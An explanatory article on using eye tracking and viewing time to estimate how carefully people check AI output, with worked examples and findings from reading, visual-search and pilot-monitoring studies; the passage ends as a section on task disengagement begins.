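# Eye tracking and looking time as measures of how closely people check AI output

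## What gaze and reading time measure when someone checks AI output

Eye tracking records where a person looks, usually with a camera aimed at the eyes. Researchers have recently used it to study how closely people check output from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a summary, a diagnosis or program code. Researchers without an eye tracker instead measure how long the output stayed open. Both measures are used to estimate scrutiny, the mental work a person does to find out whether an output is right, because no instrument observes that work directly.

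Suppose an office worker asks an AI system to summarise a supplier's contract. The summary gives the notice period as 30 days instead of 90, and the worker accepts it. A log shows the incorrect line was on the screen for 20 seconds, and an eye tracker shows the worker looked at it for 3 seconds.

The twenty seconds are time on screen. The worker spent at most that long reading the line, and may have been on the phone throughout. The three seconds are more informative, since they are long enough to read a short line once or perhaps twice. But the line looks sensible by itself, and the worker could find the mistake only by comparing it with the contract. Verification means comparing an AI output with independent evidence, such as the source, the raw data or the specification, and neither number shows whether the worker did this.

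### From camera images to fixations

In a typical video-based tracker, software finds the centre of the pupil in each camera image, and often the reflection of a small lamp on the cornea. The person first looks at a few known points, and this calibration lets the software convert eye positions into screen positions. The output is a list of samples, each with a time and two coordinates. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used a tracker that takes 60 samples a second, or one about every 17 milliseconds (ms), to record software engineers reviewing code.

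A reader's eyes rest briefly on one spot (a fixation) and then jump rapidly to another (a saccade). Only a small central part of the retina picks up fine detail, and the visual system suppresses new information during the jump, so people read mostly during fixations. Eye-tracking software has to sort the recorded gaze samples into fixations and saccades.

One common method classifies gaze samples by speed. If the gaze moves faster than a set threshold between two samples, the program labels that moment a saccade; otherwise, it labels it a fixation. It then joins neighbouring samples that have the same label. Laboratory studies usually set the threshold between 5 and 50 degrees of visual angle per second, according to *Measuring Teachers' Visual Expertise Using the Gaze Relational Index* (2023). One degree is about a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away. With a threshold of 30 degrees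 per second and 60 samples a second, the gaze can therefore move about five millimetres between samples and still count as a fixation.

A second method, which *Introduction to Eye Tracking* (2024) sets out, goes by spread. The program takes a short window of samples and adds the horizontal range to the vertical range:

D = [max(x) − min(x)] + [max(y) − min(y)]

If D is below a chosen limit, the samples belong to one fixation, and the program lengthens the window until D exceeds the limit.

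With either method, the analyst also sets a minimum fixation duration. *Lazy or Efficient?* (2026) uses 60 ms and relabels anything shorter as a saccade. Khojah and colleagues define a fixation as a rest of more than 200 ms. Hooge, Niehorster and colleagues (2022), in *Fixation classification*, found minimums from 40 to 230 ms in the literature, and many researchers who gave no value. The choice matters particularly for reading. Rayner's reviews of eye-movement research, cited in *Identifying Fixation and Saccades in Virtual Reality* (2022), put the mean fixation in silent reading at 225 to 250 ms, so a 200 ms cut-off probably discards many ordinary reading fixations.

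These selection rules can matter more than the choice of classification method. Hooge and colleagues ran seven classification programs on 90 minutes of recordings from eight people looking at photographs. Agreement between the programs averaged 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team then merged fixations less than one degree apart and dropped those shorter than 60 ms, and agreement rose to 0.93. This result came from reasonably steady signals. *Identification of fixations and saccades in eye-tracking data using adaptive threshold-based method* (2025) shows that in noisy signals, a fixed speed threshold can break fixations into fragments that all last less than 200 ms.

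Settings can reverse a comparison. *Parsing eye-tracking data of variable quality to provide accurate fixation duration estimates* reviews work by Shic and colleagues, who found that mean fixations were longer on faces than on blocks of colour when the spread limit was below three degrees, and shorter when it was above. This is an extreme case, because three degrees is looser than the limit usually recommended for adults. Still, a reader could not spot the problem in a paper that didn't report the setting.

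### The measures, worked out on ten seconds of gaze

Researchers link fixations to content by dividing the display into areas of interest and counting the gaze within each one. Deciding how tightly to draw these areas and allowing for tracker error are separate problems. The invented record below assumes an exact tracker and a screen that shows the summary (the "AI advice" area) and the contract clause (the "source" area) side by side. Every jump between fixations takes 50 ms.

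| Visit | Where the gaze is | From–to (seconds) | Fixations (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | elsewhere (the worker's question) | 0.00–0.55 | 220, 280 |
| 2 | AI advice | 0.60–2.95 | 240, 180, 260, 320, 160, 280, 240, 320 |
| 3 | source | 3.00–5.05 | 300, 340, 180, 360, 280, 340 |
| 4 | AI advice | 5.10–6.35 | 300, 180, 360, 260 |
| 5 | source | 6.40–8.10 | 320, 260, 380, 240, 300 |
| 6 | AI advice | 8.15–9.40 | 280, 340, 160, 320 |
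| 7 | elsewhere (the "accept" button) | 9.45–10.00 | 260, 240 |

With a minimum fixation of 60 ms, the usual measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Definition | AI advice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | total time the gaze spends in the area, from entry to exit, over all visits | 4.85 s | 3.75 s |
| Share of dwell time | dwell time divided by the length of the record | 48.5% | 37.5% |
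| Number of fixations | fixations inside the area | 16 | 11 |
| Mean fixation duration | summed fixation time divided by the number of fixations | 263 ms | 300 ms |
| Revisits | visits after the first | 2 | 1 |
| Transitions | moves of the gaze from this area to the other | 2 | 2 |
| Time to first fixation | delay until the first fixation in the area | 0.60 s | 3.00 s |

Dwell time is the least settled of these. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, list looking time, total fixation time and glance duration among its other names, and the definitions differ too. Adding up only the fixations gives 4.20 seconds for the advice. The international standard for drivers' glances at the road or dashboard includes the jump that brings the gaze into the area, which gives 5.00 seconds. *The area-of-interest problem in eyetracking research* uses "dwell time"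 only for a single visit and "total dwell time" for the sum. The share also depends on its denominator. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, divide by total task time, as the table does, which gives the advice 48.5 per cent. Leaving out everything outside the two areas gives it 56 per cent.

Time to first fixation needs a starting point. Both areas were visible from the start here, but a worker who has to click to open the contract can't look at it before then. *Optimizing Fixation Filters for Eye-Tracking on Small Screens* addresses the same problem in a social media feed by starting the timing when half of a post has entered the screen.

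Applying the 200 ms cut-off to the same ten seconds removes four of the sixteen fixations on the advice and one of the eleven on the source, and raises the mean durations to 293 and 312 ms. An analyst who computes dwell time by adding fixation durations now finds 3.52 seconds on the advice and 3.12 on the source, so the gap shrinks from 0.90 seconds to 0.40. A worker who checked the contract with a single 180 ms look, perhaps long enough to pick up the figure 90, would have no recorded visit to the source.

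Reading researchers also measure how long readers look at single words. A reader might fixate "30" for 240 ms, then again for 180 ms before moving on, and later come back to it for 300 ms. The first fixation duration is then 240 ms, the gaze duration (all fixations before the eyes first leave the word) is 420 ms, and the total fixation time is 720 ms. A regression is a jump back to earlier text. Some studies use saccade length, the distance the eye jumps. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as signs of detailed inspection and long ones as signs of broad scanning.

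A colleague of the worker in the table sees the same screen but never looks at the source. The colleague's eyes enter the advice at 0.60 seconds, make fourteen fixations totalling 4.20 seconds, leave at 5.45 seconds and spend the rest of the time on the toolbar and the "accept" button. Dwell time on the advice (4.85 seconds) and its share (48.5 per cent) are the same as the first worker's. The mean fixation is 300 ms, slightly longer than the first worker's, which an analyst might mistake for deeper thought. Dwell time on the source is zero, its time to first fixation is undefined, and there are no transitions between the source and the advice. A study with the AI advice as its only area of interest would score the two people as equally or almost equally careful.

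Gaze transitions are better evidence of comparison, though a person may also look back and forth after losing their place. Khojah and colleagues could interpret the transitions more precisely because they also interviewed their participants. Their study showed AI-labelled code with the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Some engineers looked repeatedly from prompt to code and back, and in interviews they described using the prompt as a requirement to check the code against.

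### The eye-mind assumption and its limits

Inferring thought from gaze goes back to a theory of reading that the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter published in 1980. As Kliegl (1982) recounts, they had people read texts of about 150 words and related the time spent on each word to properties such as its frequency and number of syllables. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024) quotes their two assumptions. The eye-mind assumption is that the eye stays on a word for as long as the reader is processing it, and the immediacy assumption is that there is "no appreciable lag" between looking and processing. If both were strictly true, dwell time on a faulty line of AI output would equal the time the reader spent processing that line.

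There is good evidence for a weaker version. Readers look longer at words that are long, rare or hard to predict, and this effect appears while their eyes are still on the word. But the effect of a difficult word can spill over onto the next one, and Carpenter and Just later relaxed their assumptions to allow for this. Kliegl objected early on that the analysis mixed up perceptual and linguistic causes, because most of the variation in time per word came from the number of fixations and much less from how long each one lasted. This makes scrutiny harder to measure, since readers can fixate more often on a line simply because it has more letters.

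Attention can also move without the eyes, which psychologists call covert attention. Mumaw and Billman, who write about airline pilots, give the example of a pilot who looks at a display while working out a complicated radio instruction. Similarly, a person checking an AI summary of a contract can stare at the summary while recalling what the contract said. The person is scrutinizing the summary, but the eye-tracking record shows only dwell time on it.

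People can also rest their eyes on something, or move them across it, without paying attention. Schad describes mindless reading, in which the eyes keep moving over the text while the mind is elsewhere. Reichle and colleagues had four people read a whole novel on a screen and report when they had zoned out. Before these reports, fixations were longer than in normal reading and no longer depended on how rare the word was. Schad and colleagues used missed errors in the text as the sign of mindless reading, and found no lengthening. Hooge and colleagues summarise both results in their 2025 tutorial. The direction of the effect remains unsettled, but long fixations can't be assumed to show careful thought, since at least in Reichle's small group they were linked to inattention.

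Even an attentive person can look at the right thing and then look away. In an experiment by Hooge and Erkelens, people searched for a circle among letter Cs. On 5 to 55 per cent of trials, they fixated the circle and moved to another item before returning to it.

Eye tracking often gives stronger evidence that someone missed something than that they noticed it. Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026) argue in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* that we can be confident a viewer did not notice an object if their gaze never came close enough to make it out. The gaze has to come closer when the object has similar neighbours, as a figure in the middle of a dense contract does, because they make it harder to recognise from the corner of the eye. If the second worker had never seen the contract before, a record showing no gaze on the source would be strong evidence that they had not verified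 the output, whereas 3.75 seconds there would leave the matter open.

### From visible to judged

To catch the wrong notice period, a person has to get through several steps, and different instruments cover different ones.

| Link | In the contract case | What observes it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | "30 days" is on the screen | a screen log or a clock |
| Looked at | the gaze rests on the line | an eye tracker |
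| Taken in | the worker registers the figure 30 | a prompt question or a spoken remark, both indirect |
| Compared | the worker sets 30 against the contract's 90 | transitions, in part; the worker's own account |
| Judged | the worker decides that the summary is wrong | the decision or correction, as the log records it |

Mumaw and Billman point out two problems with asking people what they took in. Questions during a task may lead people to monitor in order to answer them, and questions afterwards test memory as well as awareness. They propose a similar chain for pilots, from fixation through awareness and understanding to action. They think the right action may be the gold standard, because a pilot who takes it has probably gone through the earlier steps.

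Accepting a correct AI summary is weak evidence that someone checked it, because accepting it is the right decision whether they checked every clause or none. Experimenters therefore seed summaries with errors at known locations and score detection, meaning whether the person notices each error and reports or corrects it. They also need correct summaries as a control, because someone who rejects half of all summaries at random will appear to detect half of the seeded errors. Only their rejections of correct summaries will show that they are guessing.

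The worker who accepts "30 days" has made a commission error, which means following automated advice that is wrong. The term describes the outcome, regardless of what led to it. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A gaze record alone cannot establish complacency, because someone must first judge how much checking this contract warranted. Looking without seeing is a break between the second and third links, in which a person looks at information that shows an error but fails to take it in. If the worker's gaze had rested on the 90 in the contract and the worker had still accepted the summary, looking without seeing would be one explanation. The worker might also have taken in the 90 but forgotten by then that the summary gave 30.

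## How much looking is enough, and why longer looking can mislead

Whether 3.75 seconds spent on the contract was careful or careless depends on how much looking the job required. The best-known attempt to calculate that amount comes from research on people who monitor instruments.

### Senders's dials

In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders used a result from communications engineering to work out how often someone has to look at a dial to keep track of its pointer. An irregularly moving pointer combines slow and fast swings, and its bandwidth, W, is the frequency of the fastest swing in cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). By the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, reconstructing this motion from evenly spaced readings takes at least two readings per cycle of the fastest swing. Someone tracking a dial of bandwidth W therefore has to look at it about 2W times per second.

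A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.32 Hz needs 0.64 looks per second, or one every 1.6 seconds, while a slower pointer at 0.03 Hz needs only one every 17 seconds. In his later experiments, Senders used six dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz, which add up to 1.2 Hz. Watching all six as often as needed takes 2.4 looks per second, which leaves about 0.4 seconds for each look and the jump to the next dial.

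His first data fitted the theory well. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) recounts that five students watching four dials made 2.44 more looks per second for each extra hertz of bandwidth, close to the predicted 2. With six dials, the increase was only 0.61. Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 students, who pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a marked line. The result was nearly the same, at about 0.2 + 0.6W looks per second, where W is the dial's bandwidth in hertz. By this formula, the fastest dial gets half the looks the theory requires (0.49 per second instead of 0.96), and the slowest gets more than three times the required number (0.22 instead of 0.06). The students caught about half of the crossings.

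Someone who can read a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only W looks per second, which would explain part of the shortfall. Senders also suspected that overload and forgetting contributed. But the students in the replication weren't looking on a fixed schedule. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the line as when it was 45 degrees away, and they also looked more at fast-moving pointers. The slope also varied with the panel's layout, from 1.00 with the fastest dials in the middle to 0.44 in the arrangement that required the most eye movement.

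Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, then tested how much of this depends on peripheral vision. Their 33 participants did the task twice, once normally and once through a window that followed their gaze and hid the other dials. With the window, the slope fell from 0.47 to 0.095. People looked at each dial for longer at a time, but they detected 31 per cent of crossings, down from 47 per cent. The team attributes this to people having less reason to look away when they couldn't see the other pointers moving.

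An AI summary of a contract is unlike a dial because its text doesn't change. Its bandwidth is therefore zero, and by the formula it needs no repeat looks. A reader with a perfect memory could read the summary line and the contract clause just once each. Real readers go back because they have forgotten a figure or want to compare two of them, and the formula covers neither case. An error in a text also doesn't attract the eye the way a fast-moving pointer does. The model would better suit an AI agent that keeps acting on its own, because the agent's state can change while nobody is looking.

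### Nobody is complacent without a benchmark

Senders's formula at least set a required rate of looking before anyone measured the actual rate. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this a condition for calling an operator complacent. Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, summarise their argument that nobody can prove an operator is complacent without first specifying the optimal behaviour. In Bagheri and Jamieson's words, "Complacency implies under-sampling, not missed signals." Earlier studies had mostly inferred complacency from missed failures, but an operator with several displays to watch can follow the best possible schedule and still miss a signal that comes and goes between two looks.

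Moray and Inagaki also disliked that the word "complacency" implies blame. An article on accident investigation by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, *Complacency*, quotes their warning that poor system design may be at fault.

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing benchmark for a flight simulation with three equally important tasks: watching four engine gauges, steering with a joystick and managing fuel. Automation corrected most gauge faults, and the participant had ten seconds to catch each one it didn't correct. The model allows one look per second, so a participant who looks at the gauges can't look at either of the other tasks during that second. Each task has a penalty curve that falls from 1 if the participant never looks at it to 0 if they look every second. To fit the curves, the researchers had people look at one task at a time to the beat of a metronome and scored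 what went wrong between looks. The best schedule has the lowest total penalty.

The rate was one look every 4.3 seconds at the gauges, every 1.5 seconds at the steering display and every 8.5 seconds at the fuel display. These figures were nearly the same whether the automation corrected 87.5 or 56.25 per cent of the faults.

This surprising result follows from how the model penalises missed faults. A ten-minute block contained 16 faults, of which the more reliable automation left two for the participant to catch and the less reliable left seven. The penalty is the percentage of these remaining faults that the participant misses, so missing both of the two counts as much as missing all seven. If each missed fault carried the same penalty instead, the gauges would have two-sevenths as much weight under the more reliable automation as under the less reliable, and the best schedule would shift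 towards the other tasks.

Participants with consistently reliable automation looked at the gauges too seldom by Bagheri and Jamieson's own benchmark. But after the first few blocks they moved towards the optimum, and by the eighth of twelve they were looking about as efficiently as the other participants. Bagheri and Jamieson count this as evidence against complacency, which researchers expect to grow with exposure to reliable automation. Detection stayed poor throughout, so a study without an eye tracker would have missed the change. The benchmark is rough, since it assumes evenly spaced looks and no time spent looking at the keyboard, and it rests on pilot data from a handful of people. Bagheri and Jamieson offer it as a reference for comparing strategies and don't expect anyone to achieve it.

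A person who rarely checks a reliable system may be right to do so. Suppose that comparing a summary with its contract takes three minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, and that each missed error takes two hours to repair. If one summary in 10 is wrong, a check saves 9.6 minutes on average (0.1 × 0.8 × 120), well over the three minutes it takes. If one in 200 is wrong, it saves only about half a minute, and the worker should skip it. But if a missed error takes 40 hours to repair, the check saves 9.6 minutes even at one in 200.

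A similar simulation provides some support for this. In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey gave participants alarms that missed between 6 and 31 per cent of gauge faults. The two groups with the most reliable alarms spent a low, steady share of their gaze on the gauges. By the last block, the study found no significant difference between the alarm groups in how many faults the person and alarm together caught, though with 13 people per group it could have missed a modest difference. The value of looking elsewhere also matters. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, which is when looking away from the automation has the most to offer.

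### A curve for finding errors in a text that stays still

For material that doesn't change, researchers who study visual search and industrial inspection use a curve instead of a schedule. In its simplest form, the probability p that someone has found an error after looking for t seconds is

p = 1 − exp(−kt)

Here k stands for how easy the error is to find. The term exp(−kt) is the chance that the error is still undiscovered, and it shrinks by the same proportion every second. With k = 0.2 per second, a reader who hasn't yet found the error has an 18 per cent chance of finding it in the next second, however long they have already looked.

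Random searching produces roughly this curve. Suppose a page has 17 regions, one of which contains an error, and each fixation of 0.3 seconds lands on a region at random, including those already seen. After 17 fixations, or about five seconds, the chance of having hit the right region is 64 per cent, and the curve with k = 0.2 gives 63. A reader who never revisited a region would have covered all 17 by then and found the error for certain. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, which deals with workstation displays, uses these two extremes as limits on how real searchers might perform. People seem to fall in between. According to *A variable-memory model of visual search*, both extremes reproduce search times well but neither fully agrees with recorded eye movements, and the paper proposes that people search systematically but forget where they have looked.

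The curve also applies only if the person is looking where the error can be found. For a reader who sees only the summary and doesn't know what the contract says, k is zero, and they won't find the error even after an hour. Only time spent comparing the two documents counts as t.

### Hard errors get more time and still escape

Now take two errors, an easy one with k = 0.2 and a hard one with k = 0.05. The curve gives these chances of finding them:

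| Error | After 5 seconds | After 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (k = 0.2) | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Hard (k = 0.05) | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Suppose readers spend 5 seconds on the easy error and find it 63 per cent of the time, and spend 15 seconds on the hard one and find it 53 per cent of the time. Every extra second helps with both errors. If readers spent only 5 seconds on the hard one, they would find it 22 per cent of the time. But a study that pooled the two errors would report that longer viewing goes with worse detection, and someone might wrongly conclude that readers should trust their first glance.

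Readers don't have to be inefficient to produce this pattern. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* uses economic models to work out when an inspector should stop, and a simple version of that reasoning applies here. Say an answer contains an error with probability e, missing it costs L seconds of repair, and the reader settles on a looking time in advance. Another second is worth spending as long as it saves more than a second of expected repair, that is, while e × L × k × exp(−kt) is greater than 1. The best looking time is therefore

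t = ln(eLk) / k

or zero if eLk is below 1. With one answer in ten wrong and ten minutes of repair for each missed error (e = 0.1, L = 600), the best time is 12 seconds for the easy error and 22 seconds for the hard one. The reader then finds 92 per cent of the easy errors and 67 per cent of the hard ones. A reader who divides time perfectly would still look longest at the errors that they most often miss.

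The best looking times are much shorter when the AI is more reliable. If only one answer in a hundred is wrong, the best time for the easy error falls to about one second. For the hard error it is zero, because even the first second of looking isn't worth the time it takes.

### Time that comes after the discovery

Catching an error can also cause longer looking. A reader might look at every line for 5 seconds, then spend another 10 on any line where they notice an error, rereading it and typing a correction. With k = 0.2, this reader would catch 63 of 100 seeded errors. Dwell time would be 15 seconds on each caught error and 5 on each missed one. It would separate the two groups perfectly, even though the reader found no errors during the extra 10 seconds. The timing in experiments on wrong computer diagnoses, which a later section covers, fits this pattern.

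Longer looking can still help. At k = 0.2, searching every line for 15 seconds would have caught 95 of the errors. This reader never searched a line for more than five seconds, so the record doesn't show what a longer search would do.

The bias can also go the other way. Suppose the reader searches for up to 15 seconds, and the line disappears as soon as they report an error. With the same k, caught errors are now viewed for an average of 4.2 seconds, and missed errors are viewed for the full 15. So whether caught errors have longer or shorter viewing times than missed ones can depend on whether pressing the "report" button removes the line.

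### What a study has to separate

To find out whether looking helps readers find errors, a study has to count only the time before the reader noticed the error, which requires some sign of noticing, such as a key press, a spoken remark or a sudden return to the source. All are imperfect; for example, a key press comes slightly late, and a return to the source may be routine checking. But even a rough marker helps a lot. If the curve holds, the natural estimate of k is the number of errors caught divided by the total time spent searching, including time spent on errors the reader missed. For the reader who lingers, 63 errors caught in about 317 seconds of searching gives the correct value of 0.20. Including the time after noticing raises the total to 1,130 seconds and lowers the estimate to 0.06, which makes the errors seem harder to find than they are.

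Differences between items need to be handled separately, most simply by showing many readers the same seeded error and comparing those who looked at it longer with those who looked more briefly. Pooling errors of different difficulty also distorts the shape of the curve. In an equal mix of the easy and hard errors above, the chance of finding a remaining error starts at 0.125 per second and falls to 0.064 after 15 seconds, because readers tend to find the easy ones first. An analyst could mistake this fall for fatigue, although k is constant for each error. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) examines when the usual exponential assumption is valid. For some other cases, it gives a form of the hyperexponential distribution, which is a weighted mixture of exponential curves, as in this example.

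People also differ in how quickly they find errors. A contract lawyer with k = 0.3 who looks for 5 seconds finds an error 78 per cent of the time, while a trainee with k = 0.06 who looks for 12 seconds finds it 51 per cent of the time. Comparing the two makes longer looking seem harmful. In another group, longer looking could seem more helpful than it is, because conscientious people may both read slowly and open the source, and only opening the source catches the error. Comparing each person with themselves, across items of similar difficulty, removes the stable differences between people.

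Gaze can still predict performance. Eisma (2021), in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, found that eye movements in the dial task predicted detection better than a standard test of what participants knew about the dials. Unlike total looking time, the gaze measure took account of what the dials were doing at the time. Eisma found the link between gaze and performance clearest in simple tasks and cautioned that recording eye movements doesn't in itself establish such a link.

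The most direct remedy is to assign viewing times at random, as some reading experiments do. How long an item stays on the screen then doesn't depend on its difficulty or the reader's suspicion. But the reader still decides how much of that time to spend on the contract.

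## Eye tracking of people who monitor automated systems

Pilots and air traffic controllers face a similar choice many times a minute, because they watch automation that is usually right while doing other work. Researchers have recorded pilots' eyes in flight simulators since at least the 1970s. Such experiments have an advantage over studies of text because the experimenter decides when the automation fails. This should make it easy to separate looking before the failure from looking after it, but studies often mix the two.

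### How automation moves the gaze

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. Detection scores alone don't show whether the controllers looked less at the traffic when they had the aid, or looked at the right aircraft but deferred to the aid.

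In a Swedish field study, *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) used eye tracking to help explain why aircraft had come too close together in 2011 and 2012 even though the conflict detection tool had worked as designed. They suggest that a working tool can still do harm, because controllers who spend time examining its possible conflicts have less time to search the radar picture for others. A researcher who measured only gaze on the tool's alerts would miss this reduced searching and conclude that the controller was checking carefully.

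*Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) provides the clearest measurements of how automation changes where people look. Seventeen two-pilot crews flew arrivals into London Heathrow in a Boeing 737 simulator, with and without the autopilot. One pilot flew while the other monitored, then they swapped. Jarvis added up each pilot's fixations on the navigation display and on the attitude display, which shows whether the aircraft is climbing, descending or banking. The table gives the average dwell time in seconds over a 375-second period.

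| Display | Pilot | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | flying | 213 | 48 |
| Attitude | monitoring | 58 | 40 |
| Navigation | flying | 18 | 52 |
| Navigation | monitoring | 36 | 50 |

The flying pilot's share of time on the attitude display fell from 57 per cent when flying by hand to 13 per cent with the autopilot on. Jarvis thinks pilots learn from experience to expect little from that display when the autopilot is on, because it rarely shows anything that needs action. Regulators advise pilots to monitor the instruments as if they were flying by hand, which Jarvis considers unrealistic. The flying pilot's dwell time on the navigation display almost tripled with the autopilot on, even though Jarvis had matched the routes for workload so that navigating was no harder. Pilots flying by hand probably wanted to look at the navigation display more but had no time.

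These were normal flights without failures, so they don't show whether 48 seconds was too little. Jarvis mainly worries that the monitoring pilot shifts attention in the same direction as the flying pilot instead of making up for it. The totals support this only in part, because they don't show when each pilot looked. With the autopilot on, 48 and 40 seconds could cover 88 seconds of the flight if the pilots took turns, or only 48 if they always looked together. Adding up the reading times of two people who review the same AI report has the same weakness.

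### Gaze and the failures that people caught

Researchers can relate gaze to the detection of failures only if the automation fails. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, had 96 people supervise three automated displays at once. The automation was right 70 per cent of the time on one display, 85 per cent on another and 95 per cent on the third. Its failures included misses, in which it did not report something that was there, and false alarms, in which it reported something that wasn't.

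Participants overlooked the misses about 2.5 times as often as the false alarms. A likely reason is that a false alarm puts a claim on the screen to check, while a miss leaves the screen looking normal. An AI summary can fail in both ways too. If it invents a penalty clause, the reader can check that clause against the contract, but if it leaves one out, nothing in the summary prompts the reader to look.

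Participants spread their gaze about equally over the three displays throughout the experiment and caught a similar proportion of failures on each, although failures were six times as common on the least reliable display as on the most reliable. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people form one level of trust in the whole system and apply it to every part. Because neither gaze nor detection varied much between displays, we can learn little from the experiment about whether looking helps people catch failures. Participants did catch a smaller proportion of failures when the workload was high.

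In *Near-Perfect Automation*, a later experiment from the same group, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) asked 73 people to monitor three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only one miss, which 34 per cent of participants identified, and one false alarm, which 67 per cent identified. Participants who detected the failures had longer dwell times on the centre feed and moved their gaze to it more often than those who didn't. Those who caught the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern in the two minutes around it.

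Detecting the failure may have led people to look at the feed for longer, rather than the reverse, because the two minutes were centred on the failure and half of that time came after it. Suppose two people each spend a quarter of their time on a feed, but one notices the failure after ten seconds and then spends half of the remaining 50 seconds examining the feed. Over the two minutes, this person's dwell time is 42.5 seconds and the other's is 30, although they monitored equally closely until one of them noticed. Comparing only the minute before the failure would remove this problem. Chance would still affect the results, since each person had just one miss and one false alarm to catch.

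Cross-checking two independent displays should predict fault detection better than dwell time on one. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes an experiment by van Dijk and colleagues that tested this with six Airbus crews. During a simulated flight, the captain's and first officer's displays began to show different airspeeds, and the gap slowly grew. Pilots who spent more time looking at the other pilot's display discovered the fault sooner, though some of that looking may have come after the discovery, while they worked out which airspeed was correct. Comparing the two displays closely resembles comparing an AI summary with its source.

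Suspicion changes where people look. In another experiment that Sarter reviews, van de Merwe and colleagues paused a simulated flight and told 12 pilots that a malfunction would follow. The pilots then looked much more at the display that reports on the aircraft's systems and less at the main flight and navigation displays. Crews whose scans were structured and widely distributed found and corrected the fault, a fuel leak, faster and more accurately than the others.

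People who look more don't always find faults better. Brams and colleagues asked 30 airline pilots and 28 people with no flight experience to detect malfunctions on an instrument panel. The pilots looked at each instrument more briefly, moved between instruments more often and visited the relevant ones more. Among the pilots, the weaker performers made more visits in total and searched more exhaustively. People who know where a fault is likely to show can find it with less looking, so a high number of visits may just mean that someone is unsure where to look.

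### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode and accepted it

An airliner's autopilot works in modes, such as holding an altitude or following a planned descent, and short labels on the main flight display name the active ones. Björklund and colleagues recorded 418 mode changes in simulated flights by 12 professional pilots, and the pilots never looked at the label for about 40 per cent of these changes. The gaze record is fairly strong evidence that they didn't read those labels.

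In a 2007 study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, twenty experienced pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator for an hour. Three times, the experimenters made the display show a mode that didn't belong in that part of the flight. Each time, 10 to 12 pilots looked at the mode labels while one was wrong. In only one of these 30 or more cases did the pilot notice the error.

The evidence for this failure is that the pilots showed no surprise or confusion and did not intervene. The false labels had no effect on the aircraft, so some pilots may have noticed something odd but ignored it because the altitude and speed were as expected. The pilots relied heavily on such direct readings. They spent only 2.5 per cent of their time looking at the mode labels, in glances that averaged 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for other parts of the same display.

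A second problem in the same flight did have consequences. When the pilots entered a new cruising altitude, the automation switched to VNAV ALT mode, which keeps the aircraft level at the point where it should begin to descend. Mumaw and Billman recount that four of the 20 pilots corrected the mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the mode label and did nothing. Even if all four who corrected the mode had looked at the label first, only 4 of the 13 pilots who looked took the right action. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and couldn't explain why.

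Some of the nine pilots may have looked at "VNAV ALT" without taking it in, while others may have read it correctly without knowing what the mode would do. Eye tracking can't distinguish these cases, so the experimenters also asked pilots how each mode behaves. They found that gaps in this knowledge contributed to the errors. A more noticeable label could help pilots who don't take it in, but pilots who misunderstand the mode need training or a simpler system.

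Mumaw and Billman use examples like this to argue for combining gaze with other measures. An evaluator can hide the display for a moment and ask for a value, or ask pilots to call out anything that differs from what they expect. A pilot who can name the mode has noticed it, and asking what the aircraft will do next tests whether they understand it. When several actions would be acceptable, no single one shows awareness, so evaluators can instead judge the result, such as whether the aircraft met its altitude and speed targets. The remarks pilots make to each other as part of their normal duties also reveal what they have noticed, without adding an artificial task.

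The length of a look helps only a little in judging whether someone took in what they saw. Diez and colleagues interrupted five pilots during simulated flights and asked them to recall what the instruments had shown. Fixations tended to be 200 to 300 ms longer on the items the pilots remembered correctly. Dill and Young studied ten airline crews and found that looks of more than eight seconds at the mode labels were rare and occurred when pilots seemed unsure what a label meant. A slightly longer look may therefore mean that someone took the information in, and a very long one may mean that it confused them.

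Some researchers hope that microsaccades, tiny involuntary eye movements during a fixation, will show whether someone is processing what they look at. Sarter considers the method unproven and notes that it needs around 1,200 samples a second, 20 times the rate of the tracker that Khojah and colleagues used for code review.

### Long fixations while nothing happens

Supervisors can also disengage from a task while still looking at the screen. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the seconds before people had to respond, so that the measurements would not include the response itself.

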